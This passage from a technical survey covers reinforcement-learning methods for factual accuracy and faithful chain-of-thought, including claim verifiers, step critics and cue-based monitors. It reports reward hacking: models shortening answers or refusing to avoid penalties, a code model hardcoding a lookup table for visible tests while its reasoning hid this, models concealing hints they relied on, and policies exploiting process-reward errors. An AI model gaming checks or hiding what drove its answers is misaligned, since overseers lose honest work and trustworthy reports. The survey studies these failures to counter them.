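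All-or-nothing scoring also wastes rollouts. In a group of eight rollouts with 20 claims each, every rollout contains an error 35% of the time if each claim is 90% likely to be true, and about 97% of the time if each is 75% likely. If the verifier catches the errors, all eight rollouts score zero and the group gives no reward signal, even if one rollout has a single error and another has ten. Qwen3-8B started with about 21 incorrect claims per biography, so it would almost never have produced a perfect one of that length. The reward signal probably came from much shorter biographies and from ones whose false claims the stored pages didn't cover. Rewarding the latter gives the model an incentive to make false claims too obscure for the verifier to contradict. But the final test counted unsupported claims as errors, and the error rate fell, so the model didn't move to such claims on a large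 scale.

False alarms add to the pressure to write less. With a claim-by-claim verifier and the 3% false-alarm rate from the earlier example, the two kinds of reward rank true answers differently:

| Entirely true answer | All-or-nothing reward, average | F/(T + 1), average |
|---|---|---|
| 18 claims | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| 5 claims | 0.86 | 0.81 |

The smoothed share still favours the fuller answer, whereas all-or-nothing scoring favours the short one.

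Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, show what can happen without a KL penalty. Their reward is also 1 only if every claim passes, but the judge must mark a claim unsupported unless it finds clear support. They subtract up to 0.2 for bad formatting and up to 0.2 for low information density. The density penalty ranges from zero for a rich answer to the full 0.2 for one that is merely sufficient.

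A bare but true answer therefore earns 0.8. A detailed answer earns 1 if every claim passes and 0 if any fails, so it is the better choice only if it has more than an 80% chance of passing. For 18 independent claims, each would have to pass about 98.8% of the time, so the safest policy for most models is to write less.

The results for Qwen3-4B fit this calculation. The number of true claims here is the average number of claims multiplied by the share that were correct:

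| Test | Answers with no false claim | Claims per answer | True claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding (document supplied) | 47.1% → 82.4% | 8.5 → 4.5 | 7.1 → 4.2 |
| FActScore biographies | 5.0% → 44.0% | 16.6 → 5.2 | 4.8 → 2.7 |
| LongFact | 38.0% → 74.7% | 22.6 → 11.2 | 20.3 → 10.8 |

The apparent large success in the first column came with a loss of nearly half of the model's true claims on LongFact. That column also counts a refusal as an answer with no false claim. Wang and colleagues checked by hand and found that their trained Qwen models refused about 30% of the biography requests, so refusals could account for most of the 44%. In another version, they applied the reward to a summary of the model's reasoning. On biographies, that model averaged eight claims, about six of them true, compared with 4.8 true claims for the starting model. On LongFact, it still lost about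 six true claims per answer.

They call the overly brief answers reward hacking and tried two other remedies. One gave a bonus when a judge rated the answer more informative than the starting model's. This didn't increase the number of claims, perhaps because the judge gave low ratings to the starting model's answers for their many errors. The other rewarded the number of claims relative to the starting model's answer. Answers grew longer, but this version had the lowest accuracy on all three tests.

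They also compared the all-or-nothing score with the share of supported claims. The share did marginally better on claim accuracy and had a limited advantage when they counted fully correct answers. This makes it hard to credit the binary format alone for the success of Chen, Asai and colleagues. Their method also used a KL penalty and a verifier that didn't penalize claims the evidence didn't mention, and either could explain why Qwen3-8B kept its correct claims. A test that changed one of these features at a time would show which ones mattered.

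### Weighting claims and delaying the penalty

In medicine, a wrong dose can matter more than several wrong background facts, and an answer that omits the dose may be useless. Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe *Baichuan-M3*, a 235-billion-parameter medical model whose reward is meant to account for both. The task reward, R_task, comes from a rubric and ranges from 0 to 1. A simple factuality penalty would subtract the share of claims that fail fact-checking, but they note that a model could game it by adding correct but low-value statements (*dilution*) or by shortening its answer (*conservatism*).

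Their reward works as follows:

1. An 8-billion-parameter model extracts the claims, and a search agent labels each one supported, refuted or uncertain.
2. Claims with nearly the same meaning form a cluster, and one claim represents each cluster. Repeating a true statement in other words therefore gains nothing.
3. Each remaining claim k gets a weight w_k, its highest similarity to any sentence in the answer.
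4. The factuality term is R_fact = −Σ w_k I_k / Σ w_k, where I_k is 1 for a refuted or uncertain claim and 0 for a supported one.
5. The total reward is R = R_task + g(R_task) · R_fact, where the gate g rises from almost 0 at a task reward of 0.75 to almost 1 at 0.95.

The gate delays the penalty for false claims until the model answers well, so the model can first learn to give a complete answer. Its formula is g = σ(10 (R_task − 0.85)/0.2), which gives 0.007 at a task reward of 0.75, 0.5 at 0.85 and 0.993 at 0.95. A poor answer therefore loses almost no reward for its false claims.

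The design has weak points. The weights depend on how closely a claim matches the answer's own sentences, not the question. A claim extracted from a padded sentence should closely match that sentence, so it could also get a high weight. Clustering removes paraphrases, but a list of different trivial facts would still dilute the penalty.

The gate can also give a better answer a lower total reward. If a quarter of the weighted claims fail, a task reward of 0.75 gives a total of 0.75, but a task reward of 0.90 gives only 0.67, because the penalty has taken effect. The gate rises at most 12.5 times as fast as the task reward, so improving the answer can lower the total whenever the failing share is above 1/12.5, or 8%. Without the factuality term, 8.3% of the model's claims were refuted or uncertain, so many answers may have been close to that threshold.

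The trained model doesn't seem to have suffered much from this:

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the factuality reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| With it | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |

HealthBench is a rubric-based test of medical conversations, so the small loss suggests most of the useful content survived. The comparison doesn't include the number of claims per answer, which would test this more directly. In a separate experiment, training on the task reward alone raised the hallucination rate to about 8%. A fixed penalty lowered the rate but severely reduced the medical score. The weighted and gated reward lowered the rate about as much, to about 3.5%, and kept the score near its starting level.

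The method also had to check claims efficiently, since one update can produce thousands of them. Dou and colleagues stored earlier verdicts and reused them for identical or similar claims, which cut outside searches by about 85%. However, a claim can get the wrong verdict if it differs from an earlier one only in a dose, the kind of detail that matters most in medicine. The small extractor also found only 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 extracted, and the policy receives no penalty for false claims that the extractor misses.

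Dou and colleagues also probed the model's internal knowledge about the claims it made. After training, 44.9% of its false claims agreed with that knowledge, a higher share than before. They conclude that the reward mainly stopped the model from contradicting its existing knowledge and did not teach it new medical facts.

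## Checking each step of the reasoning

A reward for the final answer can reinforce a false statement made on the way to it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a deliberately chosen bad example from one of its models. The task is to find how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly calculates that he uses 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2 and gives the right answer, 12.

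Suppose four of eight rollouts reach 12. With an *outcome reward*, which scores only the final answer, GRPO gives those four an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Every token in this solution gets +1, so the update makes both "there are 2 days in a day" and the correct multiplication more likely. A *process reward* scores each step, so the update can treat them differently.

### Step labels written by people

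Uesato and colleagues measured *trace error*, the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step. They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K's school mathematics problems and had raters check 200 solutions with correct final answers from each version.

They also trained two kinds of reward model. An outcome-supervised reward model learns from labels that mark every step of a solution as correct if the final answer was right, and incorrect otherwise. A *process reward model* (PRM) learns to predict whether the steps so far are correct. For the PRM's labels, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 labelled steps.

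Each version of the model wrote 96 solutions per test problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose one:

| Training | Solution chosen by | Wrong answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR's filter on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| SFT on human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| STaR's filter on final answers | Outcome-supervised model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
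| SFT on human solutions | Outcome-supervised model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| SFT on human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| SFT, then training against the outcome-supervised model | Outcome-supervised model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| SFT, then training against the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Under majority voting, the two training methods gave almost the same share of wrong answers, but the answer filter left far more false steps in the reasoning. The trace error rates are noisy because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% is an average over raters, and it would be 7.9% if both raters had to find an error and 31.7% if one were enough, so the small differences in the last rows mean little.

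The outcome-supervised reward model did about as well as the PRM, although it was trained without step labels. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier than working out the final answer internally. They caution that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer.

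In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels for individual solution steps on MATH, a set of competition problems. Their process-supervised model solved 78% of a representative subset of the test problems and clearly beat outcome supervision. They used the reward model to choose among sampled solutions, so this result is more about selecting solutions than training a model to produce them. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain over outcome supervision at about 8% and notes that the labels took a lot of labour.

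### Step labels from continuations

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labels with an automatic procedure. It cuts a solution off after a given step and has a second model, the *completer*, write several continuations from there. A program then compares their final answers with the known answer. The step's soft score is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Its hard label is 1 if at least one continuation reaches it and 0 otherwise.

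Here are invented results for the mask problem, with eight continuations per step:

| Last step written | True? | Continuations reaching 12 | Soft score | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3 × 2 = 6 masks a day" | Yes | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| The same, then "there are 2 days in a day, so 6 × 2 = 12" | No | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| The same first step, then "a week has 7 days" | Yes | 2 | 0.25 | 1 |
| "3 + 2 = 5 masks a day" | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

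The false statement about days gets the highest score because the number 12 is already in the text. The true statement about weeks gets a low score because it leads the completer to wrong answers. The procedure therefore measures how useful a step is for reaching the answer, which is how Wang, Li and colleagues define a step's quality. They acknowledge that this definition introduces some noise.

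In mathematics, a step that leads to the right answer is usually true, but in factual reasoning a false step can lead there too. If a chain calls the Norwegian playwright Jon Fosse Swedish, every continuation may still name him as the winner, and the false step gets full marks. Hard labels work badly when the answer is easy to guess. On a question with five options, eight random guesses include the right one 83% of the time, so most steps would earn a 1 even if the reasoning before them were nonsense. A sound step on a difficult problem can also score 0 because the completer can't finish the solution.

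Wang, Li and colleagues used the hard labels, which fitted an ordinary language-model training pipeline. They labelled about 440,000 solutions, with eight continuations per step. If the average solution had six steps, that would be roughly 20 million continuations. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, giving a reward at the end of each step. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Training | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, MATH | Llama 2, GSM8K | Llama 2, MATH |
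|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 77.9% | 28.6% | 66.6% | 19.2% |
| PPO, outcome reward model | 81.8% | 31.3% | 70.8% | 20.8% |
| PPO, step rewards | 84.1% | 33.0% | 73.2% | 21.6% |

Step rewards raised the share of correct answers by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points over the outcome reward model. That share doesn't measure whether the steps became more truthful.

More recent work aims for more accurate labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) gets step labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and uses them to train a verifier that reads ordinary mathematical prose. *PRO-Step* (2026) covers models that search for documents while reasoning. Its critic checks whether each step follows logically and whether the retrieved passages support it, and writes out its reasons before giving a verdict.

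### FSPO: changing the sign of an advantage

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, check factual reasoning against evidence. Their method, factuality-aware step-wise policy optimization (FSPO), uses questions that come with relevant Wikipedia passages:

1. The method splits the reasoning into sentences. HHEM-2.1, a model built to detect unsupported text, gives sentence j a verdict v_j: 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 if they do neither. Remarks such as "Wait" get 0.
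2. The reward for a rollout with N sentences is R = R_answer + (1/N) Σ v_j, where R_answer is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. GRPO converts the rewards into one advantage per rollout.
4. Where a sentence's verdict has the opposite sign to that advantage, FSPO reverses the advantage for the sentence's tokens.

For two rollouts with advantages of +0.8 and −0.8, the tokens get:

| Verdict on the sentence | Rollout with +0.8 | Rollout with −0.8 |
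|---|---|---|
| Supported | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Neither | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Contradicted | −0.8 | −0.8 |

Training always makes supported sentences more likely and contradicted ones less likely. The answer affects the size of the change, but determines its direction only for neutral sentences. One drawback is that a supported but irrelevant sentence in the worst rollout of a group gets a large positive advantage. Another is that a false sentence in a rollout with an average reward gets almost no penalty, because the rollout's advantage is close to 0.

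FSPO can learn from a group of answers that are all wrong, as long as some reasoning chains contain more supported sentences than others. If all the total rewards are equal, every advantage is 0, so reversing its sign has no effect.

Li and Ng trained on 2,000 questions with passages and about 8,000 mathematics problems, which used ordinary GRPO. A run took about 24 hours on four H100 GPUs. They tested the models on TruthfulQA and HalluQA, where a judge model decides whether each answer is truthful, and on HaluEval-QA, where the model has to pick the factual answer from two candidates:

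| Model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Base | 38.2% → 58.4% | 48.0% → 83.0% | 39.5% → 52.0% | 35.7% → 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 36.7% → 54.0% | 38.4% → 64.7% | 32.0% → 50.0% | 51.6% → 74.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 26.4% → 41.1% | 36.7% → 67.1% | 12.2% → 42.0% | 33.1% → 68.3% |

Random guessing should score about 50% on HaluEval-QA, so the starting models' scores of 37% to 48% suggest that part of the gain came from learning to give a usable verdict. The gains also include the effect of ordinary training on mathematics. Li and Ng plot separate GRPO runs for the Qwen base model, and FSPO stays ahead of these on MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA. FSPO also beats GRPO with the combined reward from step 2 but no sign changes, so where the feedback is applied seems to matter as well as its content.

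### FaithRL: restarting from the last sound sentence

Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, studied small reasoning models that answer questions about a supplied passage. They call a sentence in the reasoning unfaithful if the passage doesn't support it. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a judge model found that 67% of answers about news articles agreed with the article, but 6% of the reasoning chains had no unsupported sentences. That share rose to only 39% when they counted just the sentences that most affected the probability of the answer.

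Nie and colleagues also tested whether these errors matter when the answer is right. GPT-5.2 used the false sentences to write new questions about the same articles, and the model got 59% of them wrong. That figure overstates the typical risk, because they kept whichever of five candidate questions produced the most errors. But the result shows that a false step behind a right answer can reflect a misreading that causes wrong answers elsewhere.

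Their method, FaithRL, works as follows:

1. The policy writes a chain and an answer, and HHEM-2.1 checks each sentence against the passage.
2. At the first unsupported sentence, the method cuts the chain, keeps everything before it and samples a new continuation. Both versions stay in the group.
3. If the answer is wrong, every token gets a reward of −1. If it is right, the answer and the supported sentences get +1, and the unsupported sentences get −1.
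4. Each token's advantage is its reward minus the average over all tokens in the group.

Restarting lets training compare two endings from the point where the reasoning went wrong. Suppose the original version earns a total reward of 0.2 and the restarted version earns 0.8. The shared opening gets their average, 0.5. Relative to that average, the old ending gets −0.3 and the new one +0.3. If the new ending is worse, the signs reverse, so a mistaken cut by the critic wastes some computation but doesn't automatically train the policy toward the worse ending. In training, the restarted version earned a higher reward than the original in 83% of cases for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 66% for Qwen3-1.7B.

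The next table gives averages over five question sets. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of answers that the judge rated as supported by the passage. The second is an F1 score for overlap with the reference answer. All the reinforcement learning methods used 16 rollouts per question.

| Training | R1-Distill 1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 / 44.9 | 81.3 / 60.2 | 90.1 / 69.3 |
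| SFT | 69.7 / 47.3 | 82.3 / 61.3 | 91.1 / 69.0 |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 77.3 / 38.7 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 81.8 / 69.9 |
| FSPO | 69.5 / 54.2 | 81.7 / 61.5 | 90.2 / 69.5 |
| FaithRL | 79.8 / 62.3 | 83.5 / 65.1 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

Nie and colleagues report that FaithRL improved answer accuracy by 7.29% over the best baseline. This appears to be a relative gain, since the average difference in F1 is about 4.4 points. The reasoning chains improved more than the answers. On the news questions, the share of unsupported sentences in chains that led to correct answers fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 8.3% to 5.4% for Qwen3-1.7B.

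Most of the improvement came from the restarts. Without them, the smaller model's share of supported answers was 67.2%, only one point above the untrained model, even though every sentence still had its own reward. When Qwen3-8B replaced HHEM-2.1 as the critic, training lowered Qwen3-1.7B's score from 90.1% to 83.4%. Against human labels on 200 responses, HHEM-2.1 had a precision of 86% and a recall of 83%.

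### Reasoning errors about facts the model knows

FSPO and FaithRL need a passage to check reasoning against. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue that many reasoning errors can be checked without one, because the model has already learned the fact it gets wrong. To test this, they had Qwen3-4B-Instruct answer 2,500 questions. A much larger model found the false step in each wrong solution and, if the error was factual, rewrote it as a separate question. When Qwen answered that question correctly, they classified the error as *context-sensitive*, meaning that the surrounding reasoning had caused the mistake.

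Context-sensitive errors affected 22.8% of all solutions, about two thirds of those that went wrong. Gaps in knowledge affected only 3.8% of all solutions, and conflicts with the context affected 7.1%. A second judge model gave similar proportions. The questions came from a data set that Hu and colleagues also used for mathematical training, so gaps in knowledge may be more common on questions about obscure people.

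If the model usually gets a fact right, comparing a step with its other rollouts can reveal an error. In *step-level self-consistency GRPO* (SSC-GRPO), the model judges whether each of the other rollouts supports the step (+1), contradicts it (−1) or does neither (0). Each verdict is weighted by 0.8 if that rollout's answer is right and by 0.2 otherwise. A step supported by three rollouts with right answers and contradicted by four with wrong answers therefore scores 3 × 0.8 − 4 × 0.2 = +1.6, whereas an unweighted vote would give −1.

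The score then adjusts the rollout's advantage A_i:

w = clip( 1 + sgn(A_i) · 0.05 · z, 0.8, 1.2 )

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the step's score exceeds the average step score in that rollout, and sgn(A_i) is the sign of the advantage. Each token in the step gets an advantage of w · A_i. In a correct solution with a positive advantage, a step two standard deviations above average gets 10% more than the rollout's advantage, and a step two standard deviations below average gets 10% less. SSC-GRPO never reverses the sign of the advantage, so a false step in a correct solution is still rewarded, but slightly less. Stronger adjustments made training unstable.

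Because w multiplies the advantage, agreement alone can't cause an update. If all eight rollouts are wrong, every advantage A_i is 0, so agreement has no effect. This avoids the cycle in which majority voting makes a common wrong answer more common, but the method requires a known correct answer.

| Method | Source of the step verdict | Needed besides the question |
|---|---|---|
| *Math-Shepherd* | Answers reached by continuations | Known answer |
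| FSPO and FaithRL | Support in a passage | Known answer and relevant passages |
| SSC-GRPO | Agreement with other rollouts | Known answer |

Without passages to check against, SSC-GRPO misses errors that come from a model's consistent false beliefs, because the rollouts agree with each other. After training, context-sensitive errors fell from 22.8% to 16.9% of solutions, while knowledge gaps only fell from 3.8% to 3.2%. Hu and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for ordinary GRPO, so it isn't clear how much of the fall came from checking the steps. The verdicts are also rough, since GPT-4.1 agreed 76% of the time when Qwen3-4B-Instruct found a contradiction between two rollouts.

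Hu and colleagues retrained GRPO and FSPO on the same data. These are average scores over HaluEval, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA, where higher is better:

| Training | Qwen3-4B Base | Qwen3-4B Instruct | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 | 42.4 | 38.9 |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 26.8 | 47.4 | 44.6 |
| FSPO | 28.0 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
| SSC-GRPO | 28.1 | 48.6 | 46.2 |

SSC-GRPO performed best, but for the two instruction-tuned models, training on the outcome reward alone produced nearly 80% of the improvement. FSPO was close to GRPO overall, a much weaker result than Li and Ng's. It did better than GRPO on HaluEval for both Qwen models but scored about five points lower on TruthfulQA for Qwen3-4B Instruct.

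### Training a proof writer against a proof checker

A mathematical proof often has no final answer to compare with a key, so a critic has to judge the argument. Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek trained such a critic in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025). It writes an analysis listing a proof's faults, then scores the whole proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Its training reward for properly formatted output was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is an expert's.

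This reward has a loophole. If an expert gave a proof 0.5 because of a missing case, the checker could earn the full reward by also giving 0.5 but reporting a hallucinated error instead. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the checker's analyses and trained a *meta-verifier* to predict those ratings. It judges whether the listed faults are real and justify the score. They multiplied the checker's reward by the predicted rating, so an invented fault lowered the reward even when the score was right.

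The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 without any loss of scoring accuracy. The meta-verifier supplied both the quality ratings and the training reward, so the ratings are not independent evidence of the improvement.

The proof writer has to produce a proof and an analysis of its own proof. Its reward, again for properly formatted output, is

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m

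where s is the checker's score for the proof, s′ is the writer's own score and m is the meta-verifier's rating of the writer's analysis. With a perfectly rated analysis, a flawed proof (s = 0) earns 0.24 if the writer admits that it is worthless and 0 if the writer claims it is perfect. A complete proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. Admitting an error therefore pays, but fixing it pays more. Shao and colleagues added this term because the writer had tended to declare its proofs correct even when the checker easily found flaws.

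As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find. The developers then ran the checker on each new proof many times and used several meta-verifications to confirm or reject each fault it reported. The confirmed faults determined the proof's label, and a proof with no confirmed faults was labelled 1. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely.

Experts judged that the final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. These results depended on a great deal of computing after training. For each problem, the search began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each proof, followed by up to 16 rounds of refinement. The comparison also doesn't isolate the meta-verifier's effect on the proofs.

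### Cost and gaming

Running a step critic during training need not take much compute if the critic is small. Nie and colleagues used 29.3 GPU hours to train Qwen3-1.7B with FaithRL and 35.6 with GRPO, largely because FaithRL's policy wrote about an eighth as much text. SSC-GRPO, which uses the policy as the judge, took 43% to 46% longer per update than GRPO. Collecting the evidence or labels often takes more resources than running the critic. Lightman and colleagues used 800,000 human labels, and *Math-Shepherd* used millions of continuations.

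It is harder to keep a policy from gaming the step checks. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned step critics bring back a weakness that answer checking removed, because a policy can exploit any model that predicts whether a step is right. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on process reward model (PRM) scores can exploit regular errors in those scores without reasoning any better. Nie and colleagues saw the policy write supported sentences that added nothing in one example. FaithRL subtracts 0.2 from the reward each time a sentence closely repeats the same earlier one, so the fifth repetition gets no reward. Without this penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's share of supported answers was about two percentage points lower.

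*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes replacing the learned critic with a program that checks each step against the operation's declared input and output types. These checks need no step labels and their results are hard to dispute, but a type check could confirm that a lookup returned a date without confirming that it was the right date.

*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes three mistakes a critic can make in finding the first false step of a solution: passing a flawed solution, rejecting a sound one and blaming the wrong step. The last mistake would not show up in a score for the whole solution, but it would make a step reward penalize sound reasoning and miss the real error. Critics may make more mistakes on unfamiliar problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that process reward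 models generalized poorly to problems harder than GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models prompted to criticize each step.

### Whether outcome reward improves reasoning by itself

Checking each step would be unnecessary if rewarding correct answers also made the reasoning sound. The evidence on whether it does is conflicting, partly because the experiments measure different things.

Li and Ng compared models before and after large-scale training for reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.8% on HaluEval-QA, compared with 70.6% for DeepSeek-V3, and it also scored lower on TruthfulQA and HalluQA, by smaller margins. They inspected 200 questions that only V3 had answered correctly and traced most of R1's errors to false reasoning steps. Their partial explanation is that if a model answers correctly with probability p, the noise in a basic outcome-reward update is √((1 − p)/p) times the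 size of the average update, or about 10 times at p = 1%. This explains slow and unstable learning better than it explains a rise in false statements. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, since R1's training differed from V3's in other ways. Several of the other reasoning models they tested were trained by SFT on R1's output, not by reinforcement learning.

Nie and colleagues tracked one model through GRPO training. On the news questions, its answers became better supported while its reasoning chains became worse, as expected if an outcome reward reinforces false steps behind right answers. But their GRPO baseline also lowered the model's average F1 from 44.9 to 38.7, which is puzzling because the reward was for right answers. The run may have had some other problem, such as chains that grew too long to finish.

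Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that GRPO with an outcome reward raised the scores of all three of their models on all three hallucination tests. Those tests score only the final answer, so the chains of reasoning could still have deteriorated, as they did for Nie and colleagues. Wei and colleagues' right-or-wrong reward had mixed effects on answers when the models could read documents.

Uesato and colleagues ran the most direct test here, because they had people check the steps behind right answers. Filtering on final answers left many false steps, but a reward model that learned to predict from the steps whether the final answer was right removed most of them. Outcome labels alone were therefore enough to train such a model, at least for school mathematics. The researchers recommend outcome feedback when a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise.

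Factual questions are more likely than arithmetic to need process feedback. A model can recall the right name and surround it with false statements, whereas a false step in arithmetic usually makes the final answer wrong. The case for checking steps is therefore strongest when people will read or rely on the reasoning, and when the developer has evidence to check it against. If only a short final answer matters, Hu and colleagues' results suggest trying an outcome reward first and measuring what a step critic adds.

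## Training stated reasoning to show what drove the answer

FSPO and FaithRL check a model's reasoning against evidence, but reasoning can pass this check even if it leaves out what decided the answer. To train against this fault, a developer needs a critic that compares the reasoning with the model's behaviour instead of with documents.

### The cue test

One such critic changes the prompt and compares the answers. Take a question with two options:

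1. The model answers the plain question and picks A.
2. The developer adds a cue, "A professor thinks the answer is B", and the model now picks B.
3. The developer checks the second chain of thought. If it gives the professor's opinion as a reason, it discloses the cue. If it argues for B on the merits alone, it is unfaithful.

When planting a cue changes the model's answer, developers can tell that the cue mattered without looking inside the model, although some answers also change by chance because the model samples its text. But the test detects only influences that the developer thought to plant, and planted cues are usually less subtle than the influences on a model in ordinary use.

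In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic planted hints in prompts, and the models often used the hints to reach the right answer without mentioning them, according to *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026).

An outcome reward gives a model no reason to do better, since a response earns the same score whether or not its reasoning mentions the hint. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, trained models with outcome rewards on three tasks and tracked disclosure during training:

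- *Hinted arithmetic.* Each prompt for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, included a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. The model followed wrong guesses more and more often, but the guessed number seldom appeared in its reasoning.
- *Code repair.* Two larger Gemma models had to fix a faulty program and earned their reward by passing tests they could see. They learned to write a lookup table that returned the expected output for each visible test. The 4-billion-parameter model passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Its reasoning described ordinary debugging and almost never showed the table.
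- *Mathematics without hints.* Qwen2.5 7B trained on ordinary problems, and the researchers added wrong hints only when testing it. As training went on, the responses that followed a hint disclosed it less often.

The last result is the most worrying, because nothing in that training rewarded the model for using hints.

Zhao and colleagues found a related decline when they used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL 7B, a model that answers questions about images, on counting and spatial questions. A judge model checked whether the conclusion of the reasoning matched the final answer. Accuracy rose, but the share of responses with correct reasoning that matched the answer generally fell. Matching is a weaker standard than disclosure. If the reasoning concludes A and the model answers B, the reasoning clearly did not settle the answer, but reasoning that matches the answer may still leave out a cue that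 influenced it.

Zhao and colleagues also added misleading and accurate captions to some training prompts. The model became better at resisting misleading captions, but its reasoning still became less consistent with its answers. Rewarding only answers that were correct and consistent with the reasoning preserved consistency. But when they combined this reward with the added captions, the model learned to rely on the accurate captions instead of judging which captions to trust. Results also varied a lot between runs that differed only in their random seed.

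### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned the cue test into a training signal. They reward reasoning that helps another model predict what the trained model would do on a different input. The method has five steps:

1. *Paired inputs.* A program inserts a cue into a two-option question. The version without the cue is the *counterfactual*. The cues include a user's opinion, an outside authority and a fake answer key, and 80% of them point to the wrong option.
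2. *Two answers.* The model answers both versions and writes out its reasoning.
3. *Simulation.* A second model, the *simulator*, sees the question with the cue, the reasoning and the answer. It predicts the model's answer to the counterfactual. The reasoning scores 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. *Rewriting.* An untrained copy of the model rewrites reasoning that scored 0, stating outright how the cue affected the answer. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version that lets the simulator predict correctly.
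5. *Update.* Training makes the reasoning that scored 1 more likely and the reasoning that scored 0 less likely. Steps 2 to 5 run for up to six rounds.

The scoring discourages false confessions as well as silence. In these typical cases, the cue favours B:

| Answer without the cue | Answer with the cue | Reasoning says the cue decided it | Simulator predicts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Yes | A | 1 |
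| A | B | No | B | 0 |
| B | B | Yes | A | 0 |
| B | B | No | B | 1 |

For a prompt x, with accepted reasoning and answer (r⁺, y⁺) and rejected ones (r⁻, y⁻), the loss is

L = −R log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − λR log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε)

The first term is the SFT loss multiplied by a weight R. The second term penalizes the rejected text, with λ = 0.4, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. As written, p is the probability of a whole chain. That probability is close to 0 for any long text, so the second term would barely affect the parameters unless the program applies it token by token. Hase and Potts saw little difference between λ values of 0.1, 0.4 and 1, which is consistent with the second term having little effect.

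The simulator makes a second prediction without seeing the reasoning, and this is used to set the weight R. R is 5 if the reasoning changed the prediction from wrong to right or from right to wrong. In most of the wrong-to-right examples, the cue changed the answer, so a high R also trains the model to follow cues. Hase and Potts chose 5 because it kept the rate of cue-following roughly constant in large models.

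They also ran the method on general counterfactuals, where a language model wrote a related question, for instance by changing "most" to "least". They kept only questions on which the simulator and the trained model disagreed about the right answer, so the simulator couldn't predict well by answering the question itself.

### What a gain of 35 points means

The abstract of the paper reports that the method improved monitor accuracy on cue tests by 35 points. (The monitor is the simulator, whose task here amounts to detecting whether the cue changed the answer.) The measure behind that figure isn't accuracy but the *G-mean*:

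G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false-positive rate))

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of uninfluenced answers that it wrongly flags. Here are invented results for 1,000 questions, of which the cue changed 200 answers:

| Monitor | Caught, of 200 | False alarms, of 800 | Accuracy | G-mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 80% | 0% |
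| Before training | 40 | 20 | 82% | 44% |
| After training | 128 | 20 | 91% | 79% |
| Flags everything | 200 | 800 | 20% | 0% |

A monitor that never flags anything is right 80% of the time but useless, and its low G-mean reflects this. In this example, a 35-point gain in G-mean corresponds to a gain of only about 9 points in accuracy.

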